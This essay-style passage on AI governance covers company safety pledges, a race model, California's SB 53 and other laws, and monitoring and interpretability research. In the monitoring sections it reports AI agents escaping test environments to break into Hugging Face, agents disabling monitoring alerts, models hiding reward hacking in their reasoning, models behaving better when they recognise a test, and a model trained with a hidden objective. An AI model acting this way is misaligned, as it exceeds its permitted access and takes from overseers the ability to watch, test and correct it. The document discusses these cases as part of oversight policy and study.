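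Knowledge of a real scandal may have had more influence. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Nineteen of the students mentioned this "Dieselgate" scandal, and none of them said they would write software to cheat a test. Students who didn't mention it were more willing to do so. The 19 may have differed from the others in some other way, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the scandal changed anyone's mind. If it did, people may take too little care over an irreversible catastrophe, since they have no past example to remind them. Near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face would be the best substitute.

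### What companies did after signing

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent.

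Companies kept some promises much more consistently than others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These results suggest that companies most reliably keep promises to do what they would have done anyway.

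Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. A company that kept its security arrangements secret for good reasons would have scored zero for them, and a few signatories hardly develop models. But the White House hadn't set up any way to check, so outsiders couldn't tell a secretive company from a negligent one. The wording was also so loose that the two people scoring the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements.

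In May 2024, companies made a promise that bears more directly on a negative singularity by signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep a risk below that threshold. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would assess and limit such risks. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep, yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies had not done it.

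The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine leading companies that summer. Seven had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework. The other two signatories, Z.ai of China and Mistral of France, had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. A panel of seven outside experts also graded the companies' safety practices, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

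Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution, but whether a company has published a framework doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

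### Frameworks that leave companies free to choose

A company can publish a safety framework without committing itself to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

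Some of the missing practices may not exist yet for AI. But a company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most frameworks omit practices that another company has already found possible. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than behaviour, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score.

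Some frameworks became vaguer over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In the next version, it replaced the number with a comparison to "historical rates". This threshold should warn of an intelligence explosion, but without a number, the company has much more freedom to decide afterwards that it hasn't crossed it.

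Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. That sounds reasonable for one company, because withholding a model does little good if customers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each can add a little to the risk the others have already accepted, and nobody is responsible for the total.

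### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy) scored highest, at 34 per cent, apparently for the version before 2026. In that version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable, even if that meant stopping alone, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up this promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It would instead publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

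A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will build the most advanced systems, and the careful one will have less money for safety research and less influence over policy. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its reasons with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

But a promise to pause matters only when pausing means giving something up, and a developer gives up the most when competitors are close behind. Anthropic retained the promise for the case in which it would be easiest to keep. Any other developer could use the same argument, and if all of them did, none would stop, even if they all thought the risk was too high. The Future of Life Institute found in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally,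 and its reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

### Why competition erodes promises

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how this can happen in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

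Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, its closest rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the rival. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e). The rival will stay behind only if staying is worth at least as much, which means

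s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. In both cases, each team makes the best choice it can given what the other will do, even though neither wants a disaster.

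More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

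Anthropic's revised policy fits this model, in which a company with a larger lead can be more cautious. A promise alone doesn't help in the model because it changes none of the values in the calculation, but a penalty would. Suppose a rival that overtook the leader by cutting safety always incurred a penalty F. The leader could then raise its safety level to (Δ + F)/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, a penalty of 0.3 would raise safety from 0.2 to 0.5.

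The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that one team wins everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that the race happens only once. Real companies release many products, and customers may avoid a product that makes expensive mistakes, so some safety work pays for itself. It is less likely to do so when it reduces a risk that customers can't see and that mostly falls on other people.

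Companies have responded by making their promises conditional. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support depended on several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping together on identical terms that others could verify. None of the three companies committed to slowing or pausing first. Conditional promises avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone, but they don't restrain development until someone has arranged the conditions.

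### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

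It improves on the 2023 commitments, which provided no way to check what companies did. Stelling and colleagues had given Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10 per cent each for external audits, so a proper auditor would be a real change for them. Anthropic's earlier policy already provided for outside reviews about once a year, but these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe. None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An auditor who can report only to the company's board can't tell the public if the directors ignore a warning.

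The accord doesn't solve the problem of competition. A signatory that dismissed its auditor to save time would face criticism but no fine, so the penalty in the race model would be close to zero. No Chinese or European developer signed, so even if all six companies kept their promises, each could still cite competition from outside the agreement.

Even the criticism may come too late, because people often discover that a company has broken a promise only when something goes wrong.

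### What principles can still do

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the general case against relying on principles alone in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, and he asked why the medical ones work better. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they owe duties to the patient. Over a long history, their profession has worked out what good conduct requires and tested ways of applying general principles to particular cases. Doctors can also lose their licence for serious misconduct. AI developers have no comparable tradition or licence, and they usually owe their main duties to an employer whose interests may conflict with the public's. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political disagreements.

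The evidence since 2019 mostly supports him. The strongest reply is that principles don't have to work alone, because they can influence what employees will accept, how the public judges a company and what later becomes law.

Employees have sometimes held a company to a vague principle. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, citing its old motto, "Don't be evil". Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025. Pressure from staff changed the company's behaviour, but for less than seven years. Such pressure may weaken further if AI takes over more of employees' work.

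Public promises also give outsiders something to measure a company against, so they can see when it retreats. Anthropic faced criticism in 2026 because it had made a clear promise and then withdrawn it, while DeepSeek had no promise to break. The companies that promise most therefore expose themselves to the most criticism. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and four of the companies the index grades weakened their promises anyway.

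The influence on law is easier to demonstrate, though some of it is symbolic. A 2023 California resolution, reproduced by LegiScan, recites the Asilomar Principles but gives companies no new duties. The Seoul commitments had more effect. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can now show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53, signed 16 months after the Seoul summit, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined if they break it. Legislators might have needed longer if companies hadn't already written such frameworks.

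The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.001 per cent of the $100 billion in assets held by the developer in the earlier liability example. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company is harder to fine if it writes "may" in its framework instead of "will". A legislature could avoid this by setting the safety standard itself, instead of fining companies for breaking standards they wrote.

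## What transparency can reveal and what it can change

A state can fine a company for breaking its safety framework only if somebody finds out. More generally, openness prevents harm only if information about the danger exists and reaches someone independent of the people taking the risk, who must then understand it in time and act on it. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Managers at the company and at NASA heard the warning but went ahead with the launch of Challenger the next morning, and it broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. Nobody independent of the launch schedule had heard the warning, and the engineers who understood it had no power to stop the launch.

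In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the chain seems to have broken earlier. California sued OpenAI over the incident that November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that its agents had escaped their test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. No court has yet ruled on the state's account, but if it is right, OpenAI had evidence of the problem and did not act on it in time.

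### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks, what they found and how much outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally explain why.

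Companies decide what the frameworks contain. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be useless, but that waiting to act leaves people unprotected. It therefore favours letting companies design their own precautions while governments collect evidence and check their claims.

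Written commitments give outsiders something to check. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss-of-control risk. The accusation is unproven, but nobody could have made it if OpenAI hadn't put the commitment in writing.

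### Near misses that nobody has to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. SB 53 defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
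- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first three categories require actual harm. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the first three categories didn't apply and doubted that the fourth did. The public learned the details because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish them.

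A law against irreversible harm should cover near misses above all, but SB 53 leaves most of them out. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to describe mistakes that hurt nobody.

AI companies have less reason to do so. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that they have often disclosed agent break-outs weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents involving OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to his office, nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. An OpenAI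 spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If companies that disclose more are sued more, their competitors may disclose less unless the law requires them all to report the same things.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The July break-in closely fits that description. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that OpenAI had opposed the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead, according to Pho (2026), in *California's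 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### Models used only inside the company

An intelligence explosion could happen among models that no customer ever uses. SB 53 requires a public risk report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company for purposes other than development or testing. A developer could therefore use a model for months to build its successor without publishing anything about it.

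The law does require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and only staff who need the information may see them. An independent office therefore receives the information, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and outside experts can't check either.

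Three months may also be too long. If AI research became ten times faster, one quarterly summary would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and 15 days would cover five months. Employees could raise the alarm sooner, and SB 53 forbids companies to punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger. But it protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something odd would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

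The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass that mark. One way to comply with the Act is to follow the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, under which companies write a framework and report on each model's risks before putting it on the market. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California requires publication. Companies can therefore include sensitive details in their European disclosures, but the public can't see whether regulators act on them.

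The duties in the EU's AI Act mostly apply when a company puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that does AI research might qualify for this exemption, depending on whether a regulator considers that research essential to the company's next product.

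### Which laws are in force in December 2026

New York and Illinois have followed California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a law very similar to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office that can add reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers SB 315, signed in July 2026, which adds mandatory audits. Neither law was in force in December.

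| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting incidents | Models used only internally | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Confidential summaries, usually quarterly | Company describes its own approach |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days | Partly exempt | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
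| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Confidential summaries, quarterly | Company describes its own approach |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Confidential summaries, usually quarterly | Yearly independent audit |

New York and Illinois define a critical incident in nearly the same way as California, so their shorter deadlines probably wouldn't have made OpenAI report the July break-in. The fines differ more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

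The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it didn't repeal any. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). These requirements would directly address the problem of internal use, but her version was still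 a draft.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

From 2028, each large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors will have access to all the materials they need. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the state also receives only the redacted copy.

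The auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague. An audit is still worth having, because it could find that a company had promised to monitor its agents but nobody was reading the alerts. A draft of SB 53 also required annual audits, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out.

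A yearly audit would be too slow to catch an attack that lasts two and a half days. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could study a model before its release, or one the company never releases, without waiting for the company to decide what counts as an incident.

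The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It employs them itself, moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff, and can order a reactor to shut down. An AI company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see or ask them to leave. Embedded evaluators are likely to notice more than auditors, but they can't do much about a company that ignores them unless they are free to tell a regulator or the public.

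There may also be too few people to do this work. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the state office that receives California's incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find experts who have never worked for a developer and don't hope to.

### Reading a model's reasoning

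A company can disclose only what its staff have noticed, and people can't read everything AI agents write. One agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a single incident can involve hundreds of agents. About 1,200 agents found the message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack, and 700 joined in. Developers therefore use other AI systems to read what agents write and flag anything suspicious.

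These monitors often read a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces, so to solve a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can therefore see part of the work as well as the answer. Sometimes the text openly describes a plan to cheat.

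In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and results. But when the researchers also penalised the stronger model for suspicious reasoning, it eventually went on cheating while revealing less in its reasoning. Developers who want to keep using reasoning as evidence therefore have to avoid penalising models for what it reveals, even when doing so would make a model look better behaved.

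A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even without such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then looked at cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Models could often answer these questions without writing much down. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models had far more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. A dangerous plan would probably be that hard, which is a good reason to keep reading the reasoning, but a more capable model can do more without writing it down.

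Monitoring appears to be getting harder. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its most capable model, whose reasoning gave monitors less information. Bonta's lawsuit cites two later disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Wood's principles would forbid using any system that people can't monitor, so this trend could eventually bring the most capable models under that ban.

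Even good monitoring may explain an attack without preventing it. METR examined the agents' reasoning after the July break-in and published its findings in late August, more than six weeks after the attack. To prevent harm, a monitor has to raise the alarm while an action can still be stopped, and someone has to be ready to respond. For an agent working at computer speed, this probably means automatically blocking a suspicious action until a person has reviewed it, which delays the company's work whenever the alarm is false.

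### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. The results are informative only if the model would behave the same way in a real one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

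Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models to consider written rules against deception before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that mattered to the task. After the training, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

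After the training, the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. They took covert actions more often when the researchers altered their reasoning to remove this belief, and less often when the researchers strengthened it. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested. Further training unrelated to the rules also made the models more aware of tests, so the problem doesn't come only from safety training.

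American researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Developers can likewise watch models in real use, but any mistakes the models make there have real consequences. If a model could do irreversible harm, realistic tests matter most in situations where using it for real, even under observation, would be too dangerous.

### Looking inside the model

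A model's internal calculations might show what it is doing even when its behaviour misleads testers and its written reasoning is incomplete. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. Researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite these lists as combinations of "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. Others responded to deception or to flaws in computer code.

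Researchers can also trace how features lead to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model did.

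*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether such tools help people find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. The model learned to do this even when it made the answers worse for users, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. It also learned to avoid revealing its aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then had three days to find it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed.

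The result strongly supports giving outside auditors more than chat access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability alone, because searching the training data also helped the successful teams. The researchers had also planted the aim, so they knew there was something to find. When Anthropic later gave a similar task to AI agents, a single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

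People learn much more from finding danger in a model than from failing to find it. If a feature linked to deception becomes active while a model reports on its work, researchers can change the feature and see whether the report changes. But if they find nothing, the danger may be absent or their tools may have missed it. Suppose people think a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit that never gives false alarms would detect 42 per cent of such aims. A clean result would lower the chance only to about 6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would require an audit that detects about 99 per cent of dangerous aims. The same limit applies to the imperfect test of a system before deployment.

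Nobody knows how often interpretability methods find hidden aims in real models. Researchers can measure how often a method finds aims that they planted, but aims that arise naturally might look different. Repeating an audit doesn't help much if every attempt has the same blind spot. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither this approach nor any other is likely to prove a system safe, and that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. It can still catch some dangerous systems that other tests miss, but a company shouldn't drop its other precautions because of a clean result.

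### How much opacity people can tolerate

People use many things they don't understand. In Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics*, Wood gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for over seventy years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it worked. Under his principle "Reject opacity", people may tolerate an opaque system for a while if they monitor it and can deal with its failures before these become ruinous, but they should reject it if a failure could spread faster than anyone could fix it. He also warns against moving an opaque system from a setting where people could manage its failures to a larger one where they couldn't.

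Wood is right to make the rule depend on whether a failure can be repaired. A patient who reacts badly to aspirin can stop taking it, and one patient's reaction doesn't make the next patient's worse. But a model that helps train its successor could pass on a fault before anyone noticed. The rule is hardest to apply when people disagree about whether a failure could still be repaired, as they do about current AI. A company may be able to say truthfully after several incidents that it kept the damage small, but that doesn't guarantee it will contain the next one. Someone other than the company therefore has to judge when a system has become too dangerous to remain opaque, and Wood's rule doesn't specify who that should be.

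Two of the Asilomar principles concern transparency, but one covers only why an AI system caused harm and the other only its use in court decisions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted much wider transparency. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argued that many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. For example, a system that advised millions of people could gradually shift their political opinions. Investigating harm afterwards would not help if nobody knew it had happened, so he wanted everyone to know the purpose and means of every advanced system, and he refused to sign the principles without this requirement.

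Hibbard expected two objections to transparency. The first was that hostile groups could copy the methods companies publish. He replied that such groups would still need a great deal of data, computing power and electricity, and that governments could detect their projects by looking for these. He also cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. The second objection was that openness gives away a competitive advantage. Hibbard replied that humanity's future matters more.

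His first reply is weaker now. Models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts, with less need for data about the world. A year's lead could also be decisive if AI research became ten times faster. Large data centres are still hard to hide, but someone who obtains a finished model's weights can run it with far less computing power than it took to train. Some forms of openness are also irreversible, since a company can't take back weights it has published.

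His second reply doesn't address what competitors would do with the information. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know more about one another's capabilities take more risks. Bostrom's conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was more careful. He thought openness about safety measures and goals would probably help, but openness about code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make the race closer, leaving less time for safety.

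Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent a race. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Rival AI companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so they may already know much of what a regulator would ask their competitors to disclose.

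The drawbacks of transparency depend mostly on what a company reveals and to whom. The public needs to know that a model broke into another company's computers and what the developer did about it, but doesn't need instructions for repeating the attack. A regulator or an embedded evaluator may need the full details, including details of unreleased models. Hibbard's demand that everyone know everything goes too far for the most dangerous systems. But his main complaint, that the public would have to trust powerful companies to judge themselves, still applies to most of what companies do with models before release.

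### When seeing a danger prevents it

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She could treat the application as incomplete until the company supplied it, so the drug stayed off the market. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey didn't know about that danger when she first held up the application, but she prevented most of the American cases because the company couldn't sell the drug until it had answered her questions.

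Under SB 53, by contrast, California can seek a fine if a company doesn't publish a risk report, but the company can keep using the model. The office that receives confidential summaries of internal risks has no power under the law to stop the work they describe. Even if an official read a summary immediately and understood that the model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the company to stop or find someone with stronger powers.

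Information that arrives after one harm can still prevent another. Since July, OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published a framework in which it promises to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Other developers can check whether their own test environments have the same weaknesses. Reporting near misses is therefore valuable, as long as a serious failure is likely to resemble the small ones before it and developers have time to fix what they find.

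That may not hold for a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, or for one that a company uses to build its successor before anyone outside has examined it. In those cases an independent evaluator would have to see the model before the company used it widely, and be able to delay that use until open questions were answered.

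## Rules that stop or slow development

American companies need government approval to sell a new drug, but not to train or deploy an AI model. A halting rule, which is a commitment or law that stops development or deployment when a stated condition arises, could fill that gap. A government can impose one on all developers, or a company can adopt its own.

### The parts of a halting rule

American stock exchanges have had a rule for halting trading since 1988. Under the current version, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. In March 2020 they stopped four times in ten days, without anyone having to debate whether to do so.

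The trigger for a trading halt is a number anyone can check, and the exchanges have clear authority to act on it. Regulators can see the trades and can punish a firm that ignores the halt. Traders also know when the market will reopen, so they have little reason to fight it.

A rule for AI needs the same parts: a measurable trigger, someone entitled to decide, a way to verify compliance, a penalty, and a condition for restarting. If the trigger is vague, people who would lose money from a halt can claim that it isn't time yet. OpenAI has promised to respond whenever it finds "an unacceptable safety risk", if necessary by slowing or stopping, but the promise contains no measure of that risk and the company alone judges it. If nobody has the authority to stop development, an engineer who sees that the trigger has been met can only try to persuade a manager.

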